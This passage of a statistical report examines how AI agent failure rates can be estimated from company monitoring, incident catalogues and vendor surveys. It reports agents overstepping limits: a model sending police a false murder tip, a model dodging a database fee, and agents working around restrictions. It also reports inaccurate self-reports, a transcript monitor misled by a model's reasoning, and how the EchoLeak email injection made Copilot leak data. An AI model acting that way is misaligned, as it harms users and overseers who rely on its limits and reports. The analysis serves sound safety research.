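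Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor too. If a monitor is worst at catching the worst cases, using its average recall in the rule of three gives an upper bound that is too low.

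### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time from internal use as well as tests. The best-known case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, which was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, but it did not describe a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model submitted a message claiming to remember someone who matched the description.

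The false tip did little harm. Philadelphia police found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ by a day). About nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have saved the police nine or ten days, while earlier detection could have saved them more than two months.

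Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A strict count of broken instructions might therefore leave this case out. It still seems fair to call it overreach, since nobody had authorised the model to give the police false information. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

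A less famous case in the same disclosure is closer to what happens in other companies, because it arose during ordinary work and no tester had set it up. One of Anthropic's researchers was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project, and the model obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. OpenAI reported a similar tendency in its own coding agents in March. The two companies have different models, staff and monitors, so their agreement is decent evidence that this is a common way for agents to fail in real work. Measuring how common it is would require counting all the sessions in which an agent met a restriction, including those in which it stopped.

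### Published rates and the exposure behind them

Anthropic has published some monitoring rates in its system cards, the documents that developers release with new models to describe their tests and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these:

| Behaviour | Share of completions | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
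| Improperly widening a helper agent's permissions | Under 0.01% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 |
| Unauthorised data transfer | Under 0.0002% | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 |

The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception.

A rate of "under 0.01%" of completions can make violations seem rarer than they are per session, because a completion is usually one response from the model and an agent session can contain dozens. If a session has 60 completions, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 could mean that an agent gets around a restriction in as many as 1 in 167 sessions, or about six a week at a company that runs 1,000 sessions a week. These figures would be lower if several violations tend to happen in the same session.

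On the same assumption, the dishonesty rate is fewer than 1 in 8,000 sessions, far below the roughly 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions that Tang and colleagues found in public coding logs. Better models may explain part of the difference, but different definitions probably explain more. An agent that wrongly reports a passing test has given an inaccurate report, and a user who relies on it suffers whether or not the agent knew it was false. The label "clearly dishonest" suggests that the monitor detected signs that the agent did know.

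These rates also probably describe agent use by Anthropic's own staff, because the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which explains why Anthropic considers its models safe enough to use, covers this kind of automated monitoring under internal usage. People who build AI models may give agents harder tasks than most customers do, and may notice problems sooner.

Developers have better data on their customers' exposure to agent failures than on the failures themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, examined nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for about half of the activity. Claude classified the calls and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

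Knowing that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible would be very useful for calculating a failure rate. Suppose ten irreversible actions in a million tool calls were serious mistakes. The failure rate across all calls would be 1 in 100,000. But only about 8,000 of those calls would be irreversible, so the rate among these actions, which matter most, would be 1 in 800.

The same study found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Failures per session would be hard to compare between those months, because longer stretches leave more time for failures. The study measured customer usage but did not count failures, so it can't provide a failure rate on its own.

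### METR's outside check

Almost every number so far comes from a company describing its own product. METR has started to provide a check with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about how they use and monitor agents internally.

In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* on misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic argued in part that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model misbehaved.

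Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. The capability argument gets weaker with each new model. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

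After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the monitoring's recall is lower than an outsider would guess, and a published rate of "under 0.01%" should have a wider margin of error.

Anthropic disclosed in its report that a classifier related to chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap, which the company did not notice at the time. This is another reason for caution, because a monitor for agents could also have a gap that goes unnoticed.

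Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

METR's investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents should go deeper. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could use this access to look for incidents that Anthropic's searches missed.

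## Security incident reports and public catalogues of failures

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic chose to share it. Other outsiders depend on what security researchers, companies and journalists publish about individual failures, and on catalogues of those reports. These sources are the main public evidence on hijacking, which is not among Meta's four failure types and which users often can't see.

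### How a hijacking gets on record

Several kinds of document can bring a hijacking to public attention. If a security researcher finds the weakness before any attacker does, the vendor fixes it and publishes an advisory. If attackers find it first, the company they robbed may publish a report on the breach. Journalists may write about either. A victim may sue, which creates a court file, although a settlement can leave the allegations untested. Apple, for example, admitted no liability when it paid $95 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings by its voice assistant Siri (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of AI incidents). The editors of a public catalogue can base an entry on any of these documents.

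The 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot became public through a security advisory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The researchers published their findings on 11 June, about five months after they told Microsoft.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack that started with an email containing instructions for Copilot. The recipient did not have to open the email. If they later asked Copilot about a subject it mentioned, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker.

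The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which reflects the damage an attack could do but doesn't show that one took place. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) and that it had affected no customers (TechRadar, *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*). Microsoft is well placed to know because it runs the service, but it also has an interest in reporting no harm. Customers had little reason to search their own logs, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told them they needed to do nothing.

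The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 caused undoubted harm. Binance published its own account within a week. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) relay the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
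2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with Binance's internal AI tools, to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. One device held a token that allowed them to deploy software.
4. On 29 October, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and other currencies followed.

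Binance put the total stolen at about $6.34 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, and North Korea denied it. The size of the loss also depends on the date of the count. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or blocked, and ten days later SecurityWeek published *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026).

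It is less clear that this was an agent failure. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes the AI tool as hijacked, but Constantin and EconoTimes do not establish how the attackers used it. They may have hijacked it by feeding it instructions that made it act against its purpose. Or they may have used it from the engineer's computer as any employee could, in which case the tool did what its apparent user asked.

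In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed an AI model. He also says this is the first large incident to raise the question publicly. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools afterwards, so it evidently considered them part of the problem. It plans to invite outside experts to review its findings but has given no date. Until they do, cataloguers have to label the case mostly from Binance's own account.

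### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

The Agent Incident Registry is the most careful attempt so far to catalogue such cases. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Collection stopped on 5 September 2026, too early to include the Binance theft.

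Each incident needed a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing that it happened. The team left out 52 leads that lacked this support. Each incident also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, which excluded deepfakes and most cases where someone only talked a chatbot into producing forbidden text.

The quotation proves only that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected.

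Each event or vulnerability gets one record in the registry, whatever its size. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent move about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. The Binance theft was some 60,000 times larger, but each would count once.

The registry sorts its records into four disclosure classes by how the event came to light. "In the wild" means a real attack or attempted attack, and a "safety failure" is an incident with no attacker. "Responsible disclosure" covers weaknesses in real products that researchers reported to the vendor, and a "research demonstration" is an attack that researchers staged.

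| Disclosure class | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The last two classes include almost no realised harm because researchers normally try not to hurt anyone. There were five exceptions, including a demonstration in which the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

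The 95% figure for safety failures has a different explanation. People rarely publish accounts of agents that nearly caused damage, so only five of the 92 safety failures were harmless. By contrast, most breakdowns in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied did little damage. Near misses are probably common in real use but almost absent from the registry. Successful safeguards are missing for the same reason. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about whether a control worked.

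The class is also broader than its name suggests. The full registry includes 44 records about physical autonomous systems that use no generative AI, and 43 of those records involve realised harm.

### Why 24% is not a measure of risk

Kumar and colleagues therefore base their main analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends mostly on how many findings from researchers the registry contains, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an agent failure, or an agent, is to harm someone.

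Of the 336 records, 242 are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved realised harm. The other 94 are real attacks and safety failures, and 78 of them did. The overall share is a weighted average of the two groups:

(94 ÷ 336) × 83% + (242 ÷ 336) × 1% ≈ 24%.

If researchers published another 336 demonstrations next year that harmed nobody, the share would fall to 81 in 672, or 12%, even though no agent had become safer. The share would rise if researchers lost interest in agents and published fewer demonstrations.

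A few prolific publishers lower the share of records that involve realised harm. The largest source, the independent security research site Embrace The Red, accounts for 75 records, none of which involve realised harm. Excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources removes 170 records, just over half the total, but only 14 cases of realised harm. That leaves 67 cases in 166 records, or 40%.

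The 40% is no better an estimate of the true risk than the 24%, because both were calculated without data on how much agents were used, and neither collection is a random sample of failures. Kumar and colleagues give a standard 95% range of 20% to 29% for the 24% figure, which widens to 15% to 38% when they allow for records that share a source. Neither range accounts for failures missing from the registry.

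### The apparent effect of autonomy

The registry's apparent link between agents' autonomy and harm mostly disappears when real events and researchers' findings are counted separately, as the underlying counts allow. Across all 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems.

| Autonomy shown in the event | All records | Real attacks and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
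|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for key actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Among real events, the share is 86% for assistants, 77% for semi-autonomous systems and 91% for fully autonomous ones. Among researchers' findings, it is close to zero at every level of autonomy. But researchers' findings make up 92% of the assistant records and only 44% of the fully autonomous ones.

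This is confounding, in which a third factor, how a case came to light, is tied to both autonomy and harm and produces a link between them. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure classes. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous. Testing this would require comparable deployments that differed in autonomy, and a count of the sessions that went well. The registry has neither. Even the adjusted figures are uncertain, because the full registry's approval group contains only three real events.

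### A taxonomy from 695 incidents

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues started with all 3,754 records in two public catalogues: 2,249 from AIAAIC, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They searched for agent products, the tag "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and reading the linked sources, they kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with people.

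They sorted the failures into 12 types, and one incident can belong to several. The most common type, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which the system went beyond what the user had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Errors that nobody noticed in time occurred in 152 incidents, and in 42 an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. A researcher at Meta watched an agent delete her emails, found that her stop commands had no effect, and lost more than 200 before she reached her computer.

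Many of the 695 cases would not count as agent failures under a stricter definition. Wang and colleagues included systems whose users took part at every step so that they could compare them with more independent ones. These low-autonomy systems account for 453 cases (65%), including some in which chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists. The other 242 involve systems closer to agents that act with little approval.

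Boundary violations appeared in 38% of both high-autonomy incidents and other incidents. Failures that left no time to intervene appeared in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. This difference is plausible, since a coding agent can delete a database and its backups in nine seconds. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts, because the catalogues reflect what people chose to document. The cases are therefore better evidence of how failures unfold than of how often they happen.

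The study also measured how many relevant records its own search had missed, which catalogues seldom report. The team read 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found that 23 of them, or 8.2%, belonged in the study. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents and found about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two catalogues. All 23 fitted the existing 12 types, so the list of types looks more complete than the count of incidents.

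### Estimating how many incidents both databases missed

Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two databases. AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both, which they used to show that one database would not have been enough. The same numbers can also be used to estimate roughly how many incidents neither database contains.

The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish.

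Here each database is one catch. Six of the 16 incidents in the AI Incident Database are also in AIAAIC, which suggests that AIAAIC contains 37.5% of all such incidents. The total is then

20 ÷ (6 ÷ 16) = 20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53.

The two databases contain 30 different incidents between them, so about 23 would be missing from both. This estimate is loose because only six incidents appear in both databases. A standard correction for small samples gives 50 incidents in total, with an approximate 95% range from the 30 already known to about 72.

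The calculation assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. This is almost certainly false. Both databases draw on media reports, so a famous failure will probably be in both and an obscure one may be in neither. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose agents caused 200 incidents, of which ten became international news, 30 received a little coverage and 160 received none. Each database lists nine of the ten widely covered incidents and six of the 30 that received a little coverage, or 15 in all. If their choices are otherwise independent, they'll share about nine incidents, and the estimate will be 15 × 15 ÷ 9 = 25. That is well below the 40 incidents the press covered, and the other 160 had no chance of entering either database.

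A smaller error could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If both databases list an incident but only one uses the word "agent" in its title, a comparison based on titles may miss the match. The estimate would then be too high for incidents known to the press, and it would still exclude unreported ones. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that their 115 duplicates show overlap between their sources but not how many events went undisclosed.

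### What yearly totals can show

The totals in news stories about rising AI harm often come from the AI Incident Database. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the consultancy RockCyber. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker has sorted 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause and type of harm. The tracker uses an AI model to label existing entries, so a rise in its totals doesn't independently confirm a rise in the AI Index's count.

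The 55% increase from 233 to 362 means that people submitted, and editors accepted, more reports. The number of failures may have risen, but press interest or the number of volunteers sending in cases may have risen too. Even if the count included every failure, the failure rate per use would have fallen if AI use grew by more than 55%.

Most of the entries also have little to do with agents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices. The total counts a deepfake scam and an agent that deletes a database as one incident each. The shares involving fraud and deliberate human misuse have risen, while the share caused by an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That fall doesn't show that such failures became rarer, because with a 55% rise in the total, a category's share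 could fall by a third while its count still grew slightly.

Different collection rules produce very different totals. In 2025, the OECD's largely automated monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month, while the AI Incident Database had 1,140 incidents in its entire collection, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents. One of its entries, OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), describes the August 2026 launch of a product that lets agents trade on customers' accounts without built-in loss limits. This could lead to losses, but the entry describes no failure or loss.

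Yearly totals are more useful when the collection rules stay fixed and the category is narrow. A sudden increase in entries about coding agents deleting databases, for example, would be a good reason to check permissions and backups, though it wouldn't show how likely a deletion is in any one session.

### Agents in the large breach reports

Companies have counted security breaches for much longer than anyone has catalogued agent failures. Verizon, a telecommunications company, has published its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) for 19 years. The leading breach patterns in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), none of them specific to agents, are system intrusion (61%), social engineering (17%), basic attacks on web applications (10%), miscellaneous errors (8%) and privilege misuse (3%).

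A general category could therefore hide an agent's role in a breach. The Binance theft would fit system intrusion or social engineering, and an agent that published customer data by accident might count as a miscellaneous error. Both labels would be reasonable, but a reader couldn't use them to count agent failures.

The report's section on AI draws on research with Anthropic into 793 threat actors, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*, so the research is more about attackers who use AI than about agents that fail at work. The data are also old for this field. Computer Weekly reported that they run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they end almost a year before the Binance theft.

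IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) comes closer. IBM found that roughly one in five organisations in the study reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of attack on AI, with average losses of $5.89 million.

The one-in-five figure includes attacks on AI systems that are not agents, such as attempts to reconstruct a model's training data. The study also examines organisations that have suffered a data breach, so the share among all companies is probably lower. The average cost of prompt injection may be high partly because companies are more likely to pay for an investigation that identifies the cause when the loss is large. A company may record a hijacking that causes a small loss as an unexplained error, or not notice it at all.

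## Surveys of companies about agent incidents

IBM surveyed organisations that had already suffered a breach. A general survey can also reach companies that had no incident and companies that had one but did not make it public. It can therefore show what share of the responding companies report an incident, which a catalogue of published cases cannot. If 500 companies answer and 200 report an incident, the share is 40%.

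The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that only 40% of businesses that identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one outside the organisation. A public incident catalogue would probably have missed most of the unreported cases, but the survey counted them. Surveys still depend on what a company notices, and on what the person answering knows and is willing to say.

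### What IRONSCALES and RSA asked

Two security vendors published surveys about agent incidents in late 2026. Hinton asked both vendors' chief executives what their figures include, in *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (2026) and later in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (2026).

| | IRONSCALES | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor sells | AI-powered email security | Identity security, which controls who and what can log in |
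| Polling company | Censuswide | Centiment |
| Dates | 9–17 September | 17 September–17 October |
| Respondents | 501 US IT and security leaders | 2,551 security and technology leaders in nine countries |
| Size of their organisations | 1,000 to 10,000 employees | At least 2,500 employees |
| Event | An agent acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content | An AI agent led to a security incident |
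| Period | Past 12 months | Ever |
| Share reporting it | 77% (57% had a confirmed case) | 40.7% |

RSA asked about a longer period but found a much lower share, probably in large part because IRONSCALES used a very broad definition. The company's chief executive, Eyal Benishti, confirmed to Hinton that an AI tool summarising a phishing email counts, even if nobody acts on the summary. In the headline of its press release, IRONSCALES (2026) nevertheless describes the 77% as organisations that experienced "Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents".

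Of the 384 companies that reported an incident, 42% said an AI tool had summarised or acted on a malicious email. Another 41% said an attacker had used an AI tool in a phishing attempt, which need not involve the company's own agents at all. (One company could report several types.)

The more serious outcomes were less common. About a third of the 384 said an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said one had wrongly triggered a payment, ticket or system change. Each group is about a quarter of all 501 respondents. A stricter count of only these two outcomes would therefore give a rate between 25% and 50%, depending on how much they overlap, and even that range includes suspected cases. Benishti had no data on financial losses. Neither vendor asked about insurance, so the surveys can't make up for the scarcity of labelled AI claims.

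RSA did not define "AI agent" or "security incident". Its chief executive, Greg Nelson, told Hinton that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot. RSA also asked whether companies had ever had an incident, without a time limit, so the share of the same companies answering yes cannot fall, even if their agents become safer. A company with a 20% chance of an incident each year has a 49% chance of having had at least one after three years.

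The people answering may also be wrong about what happened. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Such a company might blame an agent for an employee's mistake, or the reverse. Answers can also depend on seniority. ASIS's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* describes a survey in which 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to prompt injection and similar misuse, but only 35% of staff agreed. IRONSCALES surveyed middle managers and above, and RSA surveyed leaders, so engineers might have given different answers.

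### Three surveys that found 65%

Three other surveys each found a share of 65%, but they don't confirm one another because each measured something different:

- Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports the share of organisations with a cybersecurity incident that their use of agents had caused in the past year. The security vendor Token Security commissioned this survey from the Cloud Security Alliance.
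- Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. Here the 65% is the share whose agents had acted outside their intended scope, which is close to overreach.
- FusionAuth, which sells login software, asked about confirmed security incidents related to AI and identity, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*.

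If an agent edited a file it should not have touched and an employee undid the change, the company could answer yes to Cequence's question and no to the other two. In Cequence's survey, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact and 35.6% had caught a near miss. Together they make up the 65% headline figure, which suggests that more than half of the companies counted in it had only a near miss.

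Broader wording can produce even higher shares. In a survey of more than 800 people that Economist Enterprise (2026) ran with support from Rubrik, a data-security vendor, 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". SailPoint, an identity-security vendor, found in 2025 that 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for SailPoint's finding, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), so a survey percentage appears in that collection as one entry, just as a real event does.

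### Why confident companies report more incidents

RSA also asked respondents how confident they were that they could find every AI agent in their organisation. Among the extremely confident, 49% reported an agent incident, compared with 17% of the least confident.

The confident companies may be better at detecting incidents. A company with a full inventory of its agents and a log for each is more likely to trace a problem to one of them. If incidents were equally common in both groups and the confident companies noticed all of theirs, about 65% of the least confident companies that had an incident would have to be unaware of it (1 − 17 ÷ 49). That share is high, but it's possible if so many organisations can't tell agents from people.

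Managers' confidence may also be misplaced. Those who overestimate their control over agents may give them wider access, check them less, and so have more incidents. In the Token Security survey, most enterprises reported strong visibility into their agents, but unapproved AI tools and incidents were both common.

RSA's report gives two possible explanations. The companies' confidence may be misplaced, or companies that had an incident may have then invested in controls and become more confident. RSA can't distinguish between these explanations because it asked companies whether they had ever had an incident, but not when it happened.

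Another of RSA's results suggests that detection isn't the whole explanation. Organisations that could cut off a compromised agent's access within an hour reported an incident rate of 22%. Those that needed more than a week reported 70%. If good controls mainly helped companies notice incidents, the fast group should have reported more of them. (These speeds are self-reported, like the confidence.)

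The number of agents a company has could distort both comparisons. Only 19% of organisations with fewer than 100 agents reported an incident, against 65% of those with more than 10,000. If companies with many agents also tend to be more confident, or slower to cut off access, they would report more incidents simply because they have more agents. RSA adjusted for the number of agents in a different comparison. Among organisations with an identity-related incident, 26% of those that had also had an agent incident reported losses above $10 million, compared with 8% of the rest. The adjustment narrowed the gap to about 21% against 9%. RSA could make the same adjustment to the confidence figures.

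FusionAuth found a similar link between feeling prepared and having incidents. This makes the pattern more believable but doesn't explain it. A better test would be to place a harmless, unregistered agent in each company's systems and see whether the confident companies find it more often.

### From companies to agents

Asking companies only whether they had at least one incident would not give a failure rate, even in a perfectly worded survey, because the answer depends heavily on how many agents each company runs.

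Suppose each of a company's *n* agents has the same yearly chance *p* of an incident, and the agents fail independently. As in the rule of three, the chance of no incident at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

share of companies with at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a yearly chance of 0.1% per agent, the results are:

| Agents per company | Average incidents per company | Companies with at least one |
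|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The agents are equally reliable in every row, yet a company that grew from 100 agents to 1,000 would go from a 10% chance of reporting an incident to a 63% chance. In the bottom row, the share of companies reporting an incident can barely rise. If the agents there caused incidents ten times as often, the average company would have 100 incidents a year, but a yes-or-no survey would show practically no change. Economist Enterprise's 98% is also too close to 100% to show much of an increase.

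The formula also works in reverse. For small *p*,

p ≈ −ln(1 − share) ÷ n.

In RSA's survey, 19% of organisations with fewer than 100 agents reported an incident, which implies a chance of at least 1 in 475 per agent. Among organisations with more than 10,000 agents, 65% reported one, which implies a chance of at most 1 in 9,500 per agent. Because of RSA's wording, both are chances of ever having had an incident. The organisations with the most agents were much more likely to report an incident, but their implied rate per agent is at least 20 times lower.

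Their agents aren't necessarily 20 times safer. These companies may overlook more incidents, and some respondents at organisations with few agents may have been thinking of a chatbot. Agents also don't fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 agents at a company share one flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that an attacker exploits it and hijacks them all. Each agent's yearly chance of an incident is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of such companies would report one, rather than the 63% expected if agents failed independently.

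Asking companies how many incidents they had would help a good deal, because a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a company with one incident from a company with hundreds. DSIT asks businesses for this count in the case of cyber crime. Among businesses that had been victims in the past year, the median number of crimes was three and the mean was 19, because a minority were victims repeatedly.

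### How an official survey compares

DSIT's survey, which the research company Ipsos carries out, doesn't single out agent incidents, but it's a useful standard for judging the vendors' methods. The technical report for the previous edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), explains that random sampling and interviews keep selection bias low, and lists online-only data collection as a weakness of other surveys. Centiment ran RSA's survey online.

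Selection bias can be large. Suppose 20% of companies have had an agent incident, and their managers are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about agent security. The survey would then find a share of

(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%,

more than double the true one. More respondents wouldn't fix this. With random samples, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for IRONSCALES and 2 for RSA, but those margins don't cover the effect of who chooses to answer. RSA did reduce one source of bias by not telling respondents who the sponsor was.

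DSIT found that 43% of UK businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, including phishing. Because it used random sampling, it could estimate that this amounted to about 612,000 businesses. Among large businesses, the share was 69%. IRONSCALES's figure is higher, at 77%, even though it covers only cases involving AI. The surveys covered different countries and were about a year apart, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that 77% of companies had an agent incident in the ordinary sense. In DSIT's survey, the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0.

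The official figure is also steadier, at 43% in both of the last two editions. RSA reported in its previous edition that 69% of organisations had suffered an identity-related breach in the past three years, up 27 percentage points from the edition before. If both editions asked the same question, the periods they covered overlapped by two years. If the same companies had also answered both, at least 47% of those with no breach in the earlier period would have needed to suffer one in the single new year. A change in who answered seems a likelier explanation for much of the rise.

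Vendors' samples also contain unusually heavy users of AI. In IRONSCALES's survey, 96% of respondents said their company used AI agents or tools that can act for employees. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that in a survey from April and May 2026, 19.2% of businesses had used AI of any kind in the past year. Of those, 28.2% used virtual agents or chatbots, or about 5% of all businesses. The official survey includes many small firms, which explains much of the gap and means that the vendors' percentages shouldn't be applied to businesses in general.

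Like Verizon's breach patterns, the main categories in DSIT's survey, such as phishing and ransomware, don't show whether an agent was involved. Security specialists quoted in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) questioned whether the government's approach matches the scale of AI-driven threats.

Financial regulators could fill part of this gap, because they already know which firms they supervise. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI. The regulators planned to repeat the survey in 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). If they asked each firm how many agents it runs and how many incidents those agents had, they could calculate the number of incidents per agent for a whole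 industry.

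## Insurance claims as evidence

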